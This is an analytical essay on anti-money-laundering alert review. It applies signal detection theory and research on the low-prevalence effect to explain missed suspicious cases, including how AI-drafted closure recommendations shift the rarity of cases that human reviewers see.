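# Rare Suspicious Alerts and Missed Cases in Anti-Money-Laundering Review

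## How alerts are reviewed and how rare suspicious ones are

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate money, usually by moving them through banks. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and, when they suspect money laundering or another crime, to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Large banks handle too many payments for people to read them all, so software screens them first. When a customer's activity matches a rule or scores high on a statistical model, it issues an alert, and a reviewer (a bank employee or contractor) decides whether to close the alert or escalate it.

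Reviewers close most alerts. The usual estimate is that more than 90 percent are false positives, meaning that the flagged activity is not suspicious. Psychologists who study visual search and baggage screening have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The same could happen in alert review, with reviewers coming to close alerts by default. FIS, an American supplier of banking software, now offers any US bank an AI agent that assembles the evidence on an alert and drafts a recommendation. According to The Paypers (2026), no case closes until an analyst confirms it. But if nearly every draft recommends closing the alert, the analyst's job could become little more than agreeing.

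### From alert to report

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice about the paperwork required for suspicious activity reports (SARs), divides the work into six stages. A bank maintains a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, builds cases from those that look suspicious, reviews the cases, records its decisions not to file, and files SARs on the rest.

In an invented example, a restaurant deposits between $9,000 and $9,800 in cash on six days in one month. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer who splits deposits to stay under that limit commits an offence called structuring. Overnight, a rule that looks for deposits just below the limit creates an alert, which joins a queue for review. *Fighting money laundering with technology* (Demetis, 2019) describes such a queue at a British retail bank it calls Bank X. The bank switched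 on seven or eight of the roughly 100 rules its software supplier had delivered. Every night the system ran them on the past three months of transactions. In the morning about ten analysts found a list of alerts, each showing the rule that had triggered it and basic data on the customer and the product.

The first-level reviewer (Level 1) now has to work out whether the pattern has an ordinary explanation. At Bank X, that meant checking the customer's transaction history and overall financial position. For the restaurant, the reviewer would want to know its normal weekly takings and whether the deposits changed suddenly. Much of the reviewer's time goes to gathering data. PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019) describes analysts jumping between systems in search of data points and losing sight of the overall picture. FIS cites a figure from another company, AnChain.AI, which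 puts the time spent assembling data before any analysis begins at 40 to 60 percent of investigation time.

In a set of questions and answers issued on 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other US financial regulators stated that deposits just under the reporting threshold do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rule. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a wider general test, which covers activity of at least $5,000 that the bank suspects of involving illegal funds or of evading the Act. It also covers activity with no apparent lawful purpose for which the bank, having examined the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. Unlike the presence of a knife in a suitcase, whether activity is suspicious depends partly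 on whether the reviewer accepts an explanation.

If the reviewer is not satisfied, the alert becomes a case. Investigators gather more information (Level 2), and someone senior decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. In Britain, one named person at the bank, the Money Laundering Reporting Officer, makes that decision. A US bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, and up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

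The official time estimates do not cover the first review of an alert. FinCEN estimated that reviewing a case takes 20 minutes on average and recording a decision not to file takes 25, but wrote that it lacked the detailed information to estimate the time for alert review. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade body, surveyed 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets and found an average of 21.41 hours per SAR, compared with FinCEN's figure of 1.98. In a joint letter that July, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and other trade bodies objected that FinCEN's figure left out reviewing alerts and building cases. GAO's auditors, who studied 11 banks, heard of times ranging from under 2 hours for a simple structuring report to about 80 hours for each of two cases of suspected fraud involving older customers.

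*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 US banks, reports that participants employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. If all those people had done nothing but review alerts for 1,800 hours a year, each alert would have received about an hour and a half. They also did a lot of other work, so the average review time was probably well below that.

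Deciding not to file a SAR requires less documentation than many banks had assumed. *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, reports that banks had been spending heavily, and defensively, on documenting why activity was not suspicious. FinCEN's answers of October 2025 state that no rule requires or expects a bank to document a decision not to file, a practice FinCEN had encouraged since 2006 but never required. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement is usually enough, though complex investigations may need more. The answers do not separately cover closing a first-level alert, where notes were often thin already. PwC's consultants found that the free-text fields more often than not held little or no rationale, though they attributed most cases to poor note-taking rather than a missing investigation. Short notes save time but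 make it harder for a later reviewer to tell whether a closure was carefully considered.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

FIS takes its figure of 90 to 95 percent from the research firm Datos Insights in 2023, but Demetis had already quoted the same range from a PwC analysis. Swift, the payment-messaging cooperative, has published a wider range of about 70 to 95 percent, with the warning that performance data are difficult to collate. McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* puts the share of alerts typically acted upon at one or two in a hundred. "False positive", "converted to a report" and "acted upon" are three different measures, though people quote them as if they were the same.

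Counts of actual alerts are scarcer. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed over 640,000 SARs from 16 million alerts, or 4 percent. In the same study, 13 banks filed SARs on an average of 42 percent of the alerts that had become cases, a figure FinCEN has cited. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 10 in 100 alerts became cases and 4 led to a SAR. The study therefore supports a false positive rate of 90 percent if a false positive is an alert closed at the first level of review, and 96 percent if it is any alert that doesn't lead to a SAR.

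Both figures are rough. The banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud in their SARs, which makes the alerts look more productive than they were. Several alerts can also lead to one case, and several cases to one SAR, which makes the alerts look less productive. About 15 percent of the SARs that US institutions filed in 2019 were follow-ups on activity they had already reported, and these did not necessarily begin with a new alert.

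Prevalence is the share of items under review that are true targets, and it differs sharply between stages of review. In GAO's clearest example, a community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. With the SARs as the targets, first-level reviewers there saw one target in nearly 800 alerts, while investigators saw one in about seven cases. If rarity causes misses, first-level review is the place to look for them.

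Prevalence also depends on the monitoring system. When Bank X installed its software, analysts upheld fewer than one alert in 1,000. Two years of adjusting the rules raised that to 1.42 percent, and concentrating on the 14 kinds of transaction that had appeared in earlier suspicious cases raised it to between 5 and 7 percent. Adding marketing data on customers' neighbourhoods and spending brought it to 17.3 percent, and giving every customer a risk score brought it to between 20 and 22 percent. Throughout, analysts upheld about 40 to 65 percent of referrals from well-trained branch staff. These figures come from one bank, and the projects ran years before the paper appeared, but they show a two-hundredfold change in the share of alerts upheld. Demetis and the bank call this share the "true positive rate", which in most other fields means the share of real targets that are caught. Bank X did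 not know that second figure. EY (2018) interviewed banks in late 2017 and found that the conversion of alerts into SARs had not improved since 2014, while the gap between retail and corporate banking had widened. A system with a narrow target, such as the accounts of money mules who pass on criminals' funds, can have a much higher yield.

A low yield does not necessarily mean a rule is bad. INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), an opinion article by Govind Nair, uses the standard example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that 1 percent of people have. Out of 10,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 99 of the 9,900 who are well, so half of all positives are false. Launderers are presumably much rarer than 1 percent of customers, and no monitoring rule is anywhere near 99 percent accurate.

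### What nobody knows about a closed alert

All of these percentages share a deeper weakness because they rely on the reviewer's own decisions to determine which alerts were false positives. In PwC's chart of the process, the bank reports activity that the analyst considers suspicious. It treats every other manually reviewed alert as a false positive and does no further work on it. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert on a real launderer therefore adds to the count of false positives. The bank may discover the mistake if the police later ask about the account, but it may never find out.

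A filed suspicious activity report (SAR) is also an unreliable sign that an alert was truly suspicious. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress for the banking industry, argued that compliance officers have powerful incentives to file "defensive" SARs, which protect the bank if a customer turns out to be a criminal. One reporting officer told Demetis that their bank sent the authorities almost every case its software generated and let them worry about it. If every filed SAR counted as a true positive, nearly all of that bank's alerts would qualify.

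Banks get little outside feedback on whether their verdicts are right. Bank X at first had none from the authorities and later very little, so it relied on its analysts' verdicts. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* complains that people judge a SAR when it is filed, by its clear writing and ticked boxes, before any law-enforcement outcome exists. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that kept such records, a median of 4 percent of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure is unrelated to the 4 percent of alerts that became SARs. It also doesn't measure how many SARs were correct, because the lack of an inquiry does not prove a customer innocent.

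Suppose, though, that someone with perfect knowledge had marked 100 alerts and found five of them suspicious. One reviewer's day might look like this:

| | Reviewer escalates | Reviewer closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not suspicious | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

In this example, five of the 100 alerts are suspicious, a prevalence of 5 percent. The reviewer closes two of those five, so the miss rate, the share of suspicious alerts closed, is 40 percent. The reviewer also needlessly escalates five of the other 95 alerts, errors that experimenters call false alarms. The bank sees only how many alerts were escalated and how many were closed, so it records all 92 closed alerts as false positives, including the two suspicious ones. The reviewer got 93 of the 100 decisions right, but closing every alert unread would have got 95 right, because overall accuracy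 barely reflects misses when suspicious alerts are rare.

A reviewer could start to miss more suspicious alerts for two different reasons. The first is a higher criterion, which means the reviewer demands more evidence before escalating. This trades one error for the other, so misses might rise from two to three while needless escalations fall from five to two. The second is lower discriminability (d′), which is the ability to tell suspicious alerts from innocent ones, regardless of any leaning towards escalating or closing. Misses might then rise to three with needless escalations still at five. In both cases the reviewer misses three of the five suspicious alerts, but the bank's log shows 96 closed alerts in the first case and 93 in the second, only one more than before. The bank would need the true labels to know which change had happened. The remedies differ, because a warning to be less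 strict does not help a reviewer who cannot tell the alerts apart.

### Rarity and time on the task

People often confuse two explanations for missed suspicious alerts. The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time on a monitoring task passes. Both can affect a bank reviewer who works through a queue all day and finds one suspicious alert in several hundred, but they predict different patterns of misses. If rarity causes the misses, a reviewer who is used to a queue with 1 percent suspicious alerts should miss a larger share of them than in a queue with 20 percent, even when fresh. If time on the task causes them, the same reviewer should do worse at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning in either queue, and a break should help. An experimenter can separate the two effects by changing the share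 of targets and comparing early decisions with late ones. A bank's records mix the two effects with each other and with the effects of management incentives. PwC's consultants, for example, described staff whose performance measures reward the number of alerts they get through.

Bank X shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell why analysts dismiss alerts. At the start, its analysts checked about 1,000 alerts for each one worth escalating. They were demoralised and, Demetis reported, more inclined to dismiss a case that came from the software. Boredom or the pressure of volume could explain this. The analysts could also have learned correctly from experience, since the software was wrong nearly every time, and allowing for that is a mistake only if they adjust too far. Signal detection theory has a formula for the right adjustment, given how common suspicious cases are and how serious each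 kind of error is.

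## What theory predicts about rare cases and drafted closures

Signal detection theory models how someone chooses between two answers on uncertain evidence. In alert review, it treats the reviewer's overall impression of an alert as a single number, x, on a scale from plainly innocent to plainly suspicious. Impressions of innocent alerts form a bell curve around one average, and impressions of suspicious alerts form another around a higher average. Because the curves overlap, some innocent alerts look worse than some suspicious ones. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the reviewer's cut-off for escalating, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

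### How much evidence to demand

Suppose a reviewer has read the file and puts the chance that the alert is suspicious at q. Closing the alert then has an expected loss of q times the loss from a miss, and escalating it has an expected loss of (1 − q) times the loss from a needless escalation. Escalating has the lower expected loss when the odds that the alert is suspicious, q/(1 − q), are greater than the loss from a needless escalation divided by the loss from a miss.

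Those odds have two ingredients. One is the odds before the reviewer reads anything, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the alert were suspicious than if it were innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The reviewer should therefore escalate when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, β, whose natural logarithm is

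ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(cost of a needless escalation / cost of a miss)

If the two bell curves have the same width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply d′ times x, so the cut-off on the reviewer's scale is

c = ln β / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the same rule. In their example, targets are half as common as non-targets and both errors matter equally, so a person should say "target" only when the evidence is at least twice as strong for a target as against one. If one alert in 20 is suspicious, the evidence has to be at least 19 times as strong.

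The table works this out for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| | Prevalence 50%, equal costs | Prevalence 5%, equal costs | Prevalence 5%, a miss costs 19 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 84% | 32% | 84% |
| Innocent alerts escalated | 16% | 0.7% | 16% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in all three columns. When suspicious alerts become rare, the detection rate under the best criterion falls from 84 to 32 percent. It returns to 84 percent if a miss counts 19 times as much as a needless escalation. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 50 suspicious ones, the strict criterion (32 percent detection) produces 34 misses and about six needless escalations, while the lenient one (84 percent) produces eight misses and about 151 needless escalations. If every error counts the same, the strict criterion is better, with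 about 40 errors rather than 159.

Closing alerts more readily can therefore be the correct response when suspicious cases are rare. It can be called a mistake only after stating how much harm a missed case does. Maniscalco and colleagues make the general point that a strategy can be optimal for accuracy but poor for reward, so calling a strategy "optimal" is meaningful only if the outcome is specified.

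There is no agreed measure of the harm a missed launderer does, but the formula can show how much harm would justify a given detection rate. FinCEN estimates that reviewing and writing up a case that comes to nothing takes 45 minutes. The 5 percent queue has 19 harmless alerts for every suspicious one, and 19 times 45 minutes is about 14 hours. Anyone who thinks a missed case does more harm than the loss of 14 hours of an investigator's time should want the reviewer in that queue to find at least 84 percent of suspicious alerts, and to accept the needless escalations that result. Banks say FinCEN's times are far too low; if they are right, the 14 hours would rise in proportion. The threshold also rises when suspicious cases are rarer. At GAO's community bank, where one alert in nearly 800 led to a SAR, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should find only about 1 percent of the suspicious alerts if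 a miss and a needless escalation do equal harm. To justify finding 84 percent there, a miss would have to do nearly 800 times as much harm as a needless escalation, equivalent to the loss of some 580 hours.

Discriminability also matters more when targets are rare. If 5 percent of alerts are suspicious and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should find 70 percent of the suspicious alerts, while one with a d′ of 1 should find fewer than 1 percent. A reviewer who can barely tell suspicious alerts from innocent ones does best to close almost every alert, because the evidence rarely outweighs the low base rate. Thin files, missing customer data and inexperience could therefore all produce what looks like closing by default.

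The formula describes what a reviewer should do, but people follow it only loosely. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, review a long line of experiments in which people moved their criterion in the right direction but too little, a pattern called "sluggish beta". A reviewer who did this would not become as strict as the rarity of suspicious cases alone warrants, and would also respond too little to being told that misses are very serious.

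The reviewer also has to know the prevalence, but can only guess at it without ever learning which closures were wrong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predicted shift towards "no" is common in image search, but that in some judgement tasks without feedback, people instead widen the category as its clear examples become rare.

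A strict reviewer still escalates an alert when the evidence is strong enough, which in the 5 percent queue means evidence that a launderer is 19 times as likely to produce as an honest customer. A reviewer who closes by default would close even that alert, perhaps because they never saw the evidence.

### Evidence judged harmless and evidence never opened

The formula assumes that the reviewer has all the evidence in view. In practice, the reviewer has to decide how much of it to look at, and research on visual search offers a theory of that decision. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that people searching an image use two thresholds. One is a criterion for calling an item a target. The other is a quitting threshold, which determines how long they search before answering that there is no target.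 When targets are rare, people may require stronger evidence to call an item a target, quit sooner, or both, and either change raises the miss rate.

Eye-tracking can often show which threshold was responsible for a missed target, even when the wrong answers are identical. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* (Godwin, Hout and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a person whose eyes never landed on the target with one who looked straight at it and failed to recognise it.

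In alert review, either error could lead a reviewer to miss the restaurant with six cash deposits just under $10,000. One reviewer opens the account history, sees that the deposits are twice the usual weekly takings, and decides that the restaurant had a good month. This reviewer saw the evidence and judged it harmless, so the criterion was too high. Another knows that restaurants handle cash and closes the alert without opening the history, so the quitting threshold was too low. Both might write "cash-intensive business, activity consistent with profile". A log of which records the reviewer opened and for how long is the closest thing a bank has to an eye-tracker, though opening a record doesn't prove that anyone read it.

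The two failures need different corrections. Making the first reviewer open more records may only produce more facts to explain away. Telling the second reviewer to be more suspicious may have no effect, because that reviewer never saw anything suspicious.

Stopping a review early can be rational for the same reason as setting a high criterion. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a paper on decisions in visual search, treats the choice to stop as a trade between time saved and targets missed. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer has read the basic file and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the alert is suspicious. Checking the people on the other side of the payments would take ten minutes and expose half of any remaining suspicious cases. The check would then find something once in 200 alerts, so each discovery would take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If the chance were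 10 percent, each discovery would take a little over three hours. The rarer suspicious cases are, the less each further check is worth the time, and a reviewer with a daily quota would sense this without calculating it.

Most models of how people set a quitting threshold assume that feedback on misses teaches them to search longer, but reviewers seldom get such feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggest that people without feedback set their threshold by how long they take to find the targets they do find. In a bank, structuring often shows on the first screen, while a chain of shell companies may take an hour to trace. If reviewers also set their thresholds this way, those whose successes are nearly all quick will learn to stop at about the point where quick cases become apparent, and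 they will seldom find out that they missed the slow ones.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses another mechanism, guidance, which concerns where people look first. A reviewer whose past suspicious cases all involved cash would probably open the cash records first and might close the alert before reaching the wire transfers.

The analogy with image search is limited because a gun in an X-ray image is one object in one place, while a laundering pattern may consist of 30 payments, none of them remarkable alone. A reviewer can open every record and still not see the pattern. Such a miss reflects poor discriminability rather than a reviewer giving up early or setting a high bar for any single item.

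### Whose costs count

The economics of enforcement suggests fewer closures, whereas everything so far suggests that rarity leads to more. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of how a government uses fines to make banks report suspicious transactions, and concluded that banks are likely to report too much.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may be money laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it receives a high or low signal that is right more often than wrong. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government investigates, harder if the report is informative, and fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report. It does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer. Regulators formally punish inadequate procedures rather than single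 omissions, but Takáts argues that the practical test of a procedure is whether it caught what later turned out to be suspicious.

The bank's behaviour depends on the size of the fine. If fines are very low, it doesn't monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only high signals, which is what the government wants. Above that range, it reports low signals too, because the fine, multiplied by the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering and the chance that the government discovers it, exceeds the cost of a report. Riggs Bank paid $25 million for failing to file reports. If a single omission could cost that much and a report costs $1,000 to write, a bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of being laundering that ends in a prosecution.

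In Takáts's model, once the bank reports every transaction, the government learns nothing from its reports, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would have had with no reports at all. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing "just in case". He also warned that technology would make the problem worse by lowering the cost of reporting, which applies to software that drafts reports today.

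His evidence is suggestive at best. Reports from US deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. Fines rose over the same period, and FinCEN complained of defensive filing. But prosecutions depend on many things besides the quality of reports, and the series covers only eight years.

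In the criterion formula, large fines make a miss so expensive that β falls far below 1 and the bank should escalate nearly every alert. Yet banks close most alerts at the first review. The model does not account for this because it treats the bank as a single decision-maker. In a real bank, the fear of fines may weigh heavily on the compliance officer who signs off on a decision not to file, and much less on a contractor with 60 alerts to clear by evening. The bank can then close too many alerts at the first review and still file too many reports at the end of the process.

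It is an open question whether reviewers share the bank's incentive, but the formula shows how much could depend on it. In an invented example, escalating an alert takes a reviewer 30 minutes longer than closing it. A discovered miss causes the reviewer the equivalent of 40 hours of trouble, but only one miss in 100 is discovered. The expected trouble from a miss is then 24 minutes, less than the extra time needed to escalate. A reviewer who cared about nothing else would close every alert, even the obviously suspicious ones. Now suppose that quality checks uncover one miss in ten, while the bank's fine stays the same. The expected trouble from a miss rises to four hours, and the same reviewer, with a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 5 percent, would find 69 percent of suspicious alerts.

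Real reviewers also have professional pride, a dislike of crime and a manager who may be strict about missed cases. A bank can push them towards escalation by punishing every error an audit finds, or towards closure by counting alerts cleared per day, as PwC's consultants saw.

### What an agent's sorting does to prevalence

An AI agent that drafts a recommendation on every alert splits the queue in two. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 alerts, 50 are suspicious. The agent recommends escalating 140 alerts, of which 45 are suspicious and 95 are harmless. It writes a no-concern draft for each of the other 860, five of which are suspicious.

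By most standards this is a good agent, since it catches 90 percent of suspicious alerts and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent ones. Before sorting, 5 percent of all alerts were suspicious. After sorting, 32 percent of the flagged alerts are suspicious, compared with 0.6 percent, or one in 172, of those with no-concern drafts. A reviewer who confirmed all 860 no-concern drafts without reading them would be right 99.4 percent of the time. At 40 drafts a day, a reviewer would see a wrong one about every four working days and might not notice it.

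A more accurate agent would let fewer launderers through, but each would be harder for a human reviewer to find because wrong drafts would be rarer. If the agent caught 49 of the 50 suspicious alerts and flagged the same 95 harmless ones, only one of its 856 drafted closures would be wrong.

According to the theory, the reviewer should respond to the draft. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the rule for any system that issues a yes-or-no warning. A person does best with a lower criterion when the system warns and a higher one when it does not. Meyer and Kuchar calculate each criterion by putting the updated prevalence, with or without a warning, into the criterion formula. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best detection rates are as follows.

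| | Before sorting | No-concern drafts | Flagged alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 860 | 140 |
| Suspicious alerts | 50 (5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 45 (32%) |
| Best detection rate, equal costs | 32% | 6% | 73% |
| Best detection rate, a miss costs 19 times as much | 84% | 46% | 98% |

Even when misses are treated as much worse than needless escalations, the theory predicts that a rational reviewer will miss more than half of the suspicious cases among the no-concern drafts. The reviewer finds 84 percent of suspicious cases without the agent, but only 46 percent of those among the no-concern drafts. Together, the reviewer and the agent find between 46 and 47 of the 50 suspicious cases, compared with 42 for the reviewer alone, and make fewer than half as many needless escalations.

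A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Suppose a bank finds that its reviewers catch 20 percent of the suspicious cases among no-concern drafts. For reviewers with a d′ of 2, that rate is about right if a miss is four times as bad as a needless escalation. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the reviewers are relying on the agent too heavily. In experiments, people give too much weight to poor aids and too little to good ones.

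The calculation also assumes that the reviewer faces the same consequences as the bank, reads the same evidence as before and forms a judgement independent of the agent's. All three assumptions are doubtful when an agent gathers the evidence and writes a fluent paragraph about it. The quitting threshold could fall to the length of the draft, because the end of the paragraph is an obvious place to stop reading. However, a draft that includes reasons can be easier to check than a bare yes or no. If the stated reason is that the restaurant's deposits match its seasonal takings, the reviewer knows which record to open.

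### When the pair finds more than the reviewer alone

Real reviewers will not follow the formula exactly, so this example uses detection rates directly, again with invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 70 percent of suspicious alerts, or 35 of the 50. With the agent's help, the same reviewer finds 90 percent of the suspicious alerts the agent flags, because the flag prompts a closer look, but only 20 percent of those with a no-concern draft.

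On average, the pair then finds 40.5 of the 45 flagged cases and one of the other five. The total of 41.5 is 6.5 more than the reviewer found alone, even though the reviewer has become much worse at catching what the agent missed. An experiment that tested only the no-concern drafts would correctly show a fall in detection from 70 to 20 percent, while one that counted all 50 cases would correctly show an improvement.

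The outcome depends on how many suspicious alerts the agent flags. If it flags a share h of them, the reviewer and agent together find a share 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h). This matches the lone reviewer's 0.7 when h is about 0.71, or about 36 of the 50 suspicious alerts. If the agent flagged only 60 percent, the pair would find 31, four fewer than the reviewer alone. A bank therefore needs to know its agent's detection rate to tell whether the drafts help, and it can't work out that rate from its reviewers' verdicts.

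The share of suspicious cases the agent must flag to break even depends on how many the reviewer finds with and without it. If the lone reviewer found 80 percent instead of 70, the agent would have to flag 86 percent. If the lone reviewer found 70 percent and the aided reviewer still found half of the cases among the no-concern drafts, 50 percent would be enough. The agent has to flag more cases when the reviewer catches fewer of the ones it misses.

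A bank could try to strengthen that check, but because suspicious alerts are rare, each additional case found would take many hours of review. Suppose that reading every no-concern draft carefully restored the reviewer's old detection rate of 70 percent and took ten extra minutes per alert. The bank would find 3.5 of the five missed cases instead of one, and the 2.5 additional cases would take 143 hours of work, or 57 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how much harm a missed case does.

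The cases the agent misses may be harder for the reviewer to catch than ordinary cases, although the reasoning above assumes the usual catch rate. For example, if a launderer copies the turnover of a real business, the account may look normal to both the agent and the reviewer. Meyer and Kuchar point out that a person and an aid often work from related information, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

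Suppose, as an extreme case, that the five cases the agent misses are so well disguised that the reviewer would never find them, with or without a draft. The lone reviewer's 35 successes must then all lie among the other 45. The pair finds 40.5 cases, only one fewer than before. The reviewer catches none of the five, which looks like blind trust in the agent, but the drafts didn't cause those misses, because a reviewer working alone would have missed the same five. The 143 hours of careful reading that recovered 2.5 cases would now recover none. If the reviewer never finds an unflagged case, the agent has to flag 78 percent of suspicious alerts for the pair to break even, up from 71 percent.

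At the opposite extreme, the agent misses cases that a human would find easy, perhaps because the reviewer knows that the shop in question closed last year. A reviewer working alone would have caught all five launderers. If the reviewer catches only one after seeing the no-concern drafts, the bank misses four it would otherwise have caught. Careful checking is most valuable in this situation.

A low detection rate among suspicious cases with no-concern drafts could reflect misplaced trust in the draft, a sensible response to rarity, or hard cases. Separating these explanations requires giving the same suspicious cases to reviewers with and without the draft. This comparison can still miss errors that both groups share. If the agent leaves a record out of the evidence file and both groups work from that file, neither can find what the record would have shown.

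## Experiments on searching images for rare targets

Unlike banks, psychologists who make their own images know where every target is, so they can change how often targets appear and count the misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, did this with a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for a tool on screens cluttered with overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs. They could take as long as they liked to answer, and after each answer they learned whether it was right.

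The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16 percent when one screen in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. If 90 percent of alerts are false positives, the closest match to alert review is the one-in-ten condition, where the miss rate was a little more than double the rate when half the screens contained a tool. The more often quoted 30 percent figure fits a first-level queue in which about one alert in 100 is suspicious.

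Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "no" answers leads people to stop searching sooner and sooner, until they give up in less time than it takes on average to find a target. In the two-threshold account, this is a fall in the quitting threshold.

### Luggage, screeners and a smartphone game

In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team repeated the work with simulated X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, and tried to eliminate the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists seven changes the team made to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly, having two people search the same images together, putting several targets in one image, and mixing rare targets with frequent ones. Of the seven, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback after each answer led people to find more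 of the rare targets, but this also raised false alarms.

The failure of mixing rare and frequent targets matters for a bank because "suspicious" covers many kinds of activity. A queue may contain plenty of structuring and almost no trade-based laundering, in which criminals move money by misstating the price of goods. Finding the structuring might do little to keep reviewers ready for trade-based laundering. The second experiment of 2005 had already shown a similar pattern, with people missing 11 percent of targets that appeared on 44 percent of trials, 25 percent of those on 10 percent, and 52 percent of those on 1 percent. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, also found that people detected a target better the more often that particular target appeared. Offering higher rewards for some targets than for others helped people find the rare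 ones, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

The largest body of data on very rare targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 27 percent of these, compared with 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so going from one appearance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 raised detection about as much as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

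People playing a game in their free time have little reason to be careful, and some items may have been harder to see. Players also didn't expect the ultra-rare items and had very little practice recognising them, and the data cannot separate these two effects of rarity. A reviewer who has seen one case of trade-based laundering in a career has both problems, and training would help only with the lack of practice.

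Professional searchers show a similar pattern. In 2013 Wolfe and three co-authors published tests of 125 newly trained US airport screeners, conducted during the final evaluation of their training. The screeners looked for threats in five sets of simulated bags. Threats appeared in at most 5 percent of the bags in the first three sets and in half of those in the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. The design doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. The fourth set also came with feedback, which the first three lacked, and the screeners had already practised on three sets. Either could account for some of the improvement, including the part that lasted.

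### Cancers hidden in a clinic's ordinary work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the experiment closest to alert review. The researchers took 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, and gave them fictitious names and dates of birth. Over nine months they slipped the images into the normal screening work of 14 specialist radiologists at an urban hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The researchers added the images slowly enough that the share of cancers in the daily work rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent.

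Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. Half the cases were cancers, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30 percent of the same cancers in the clinic. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27 percent compared with 20 percent in the clinic, but that difference could have been chance.

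All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The signs of cancer were therefore visible to specialists from the same practice. A bank would worry most about this kind of error, because the evidence is in the file and a competent colleague would have acted on it.

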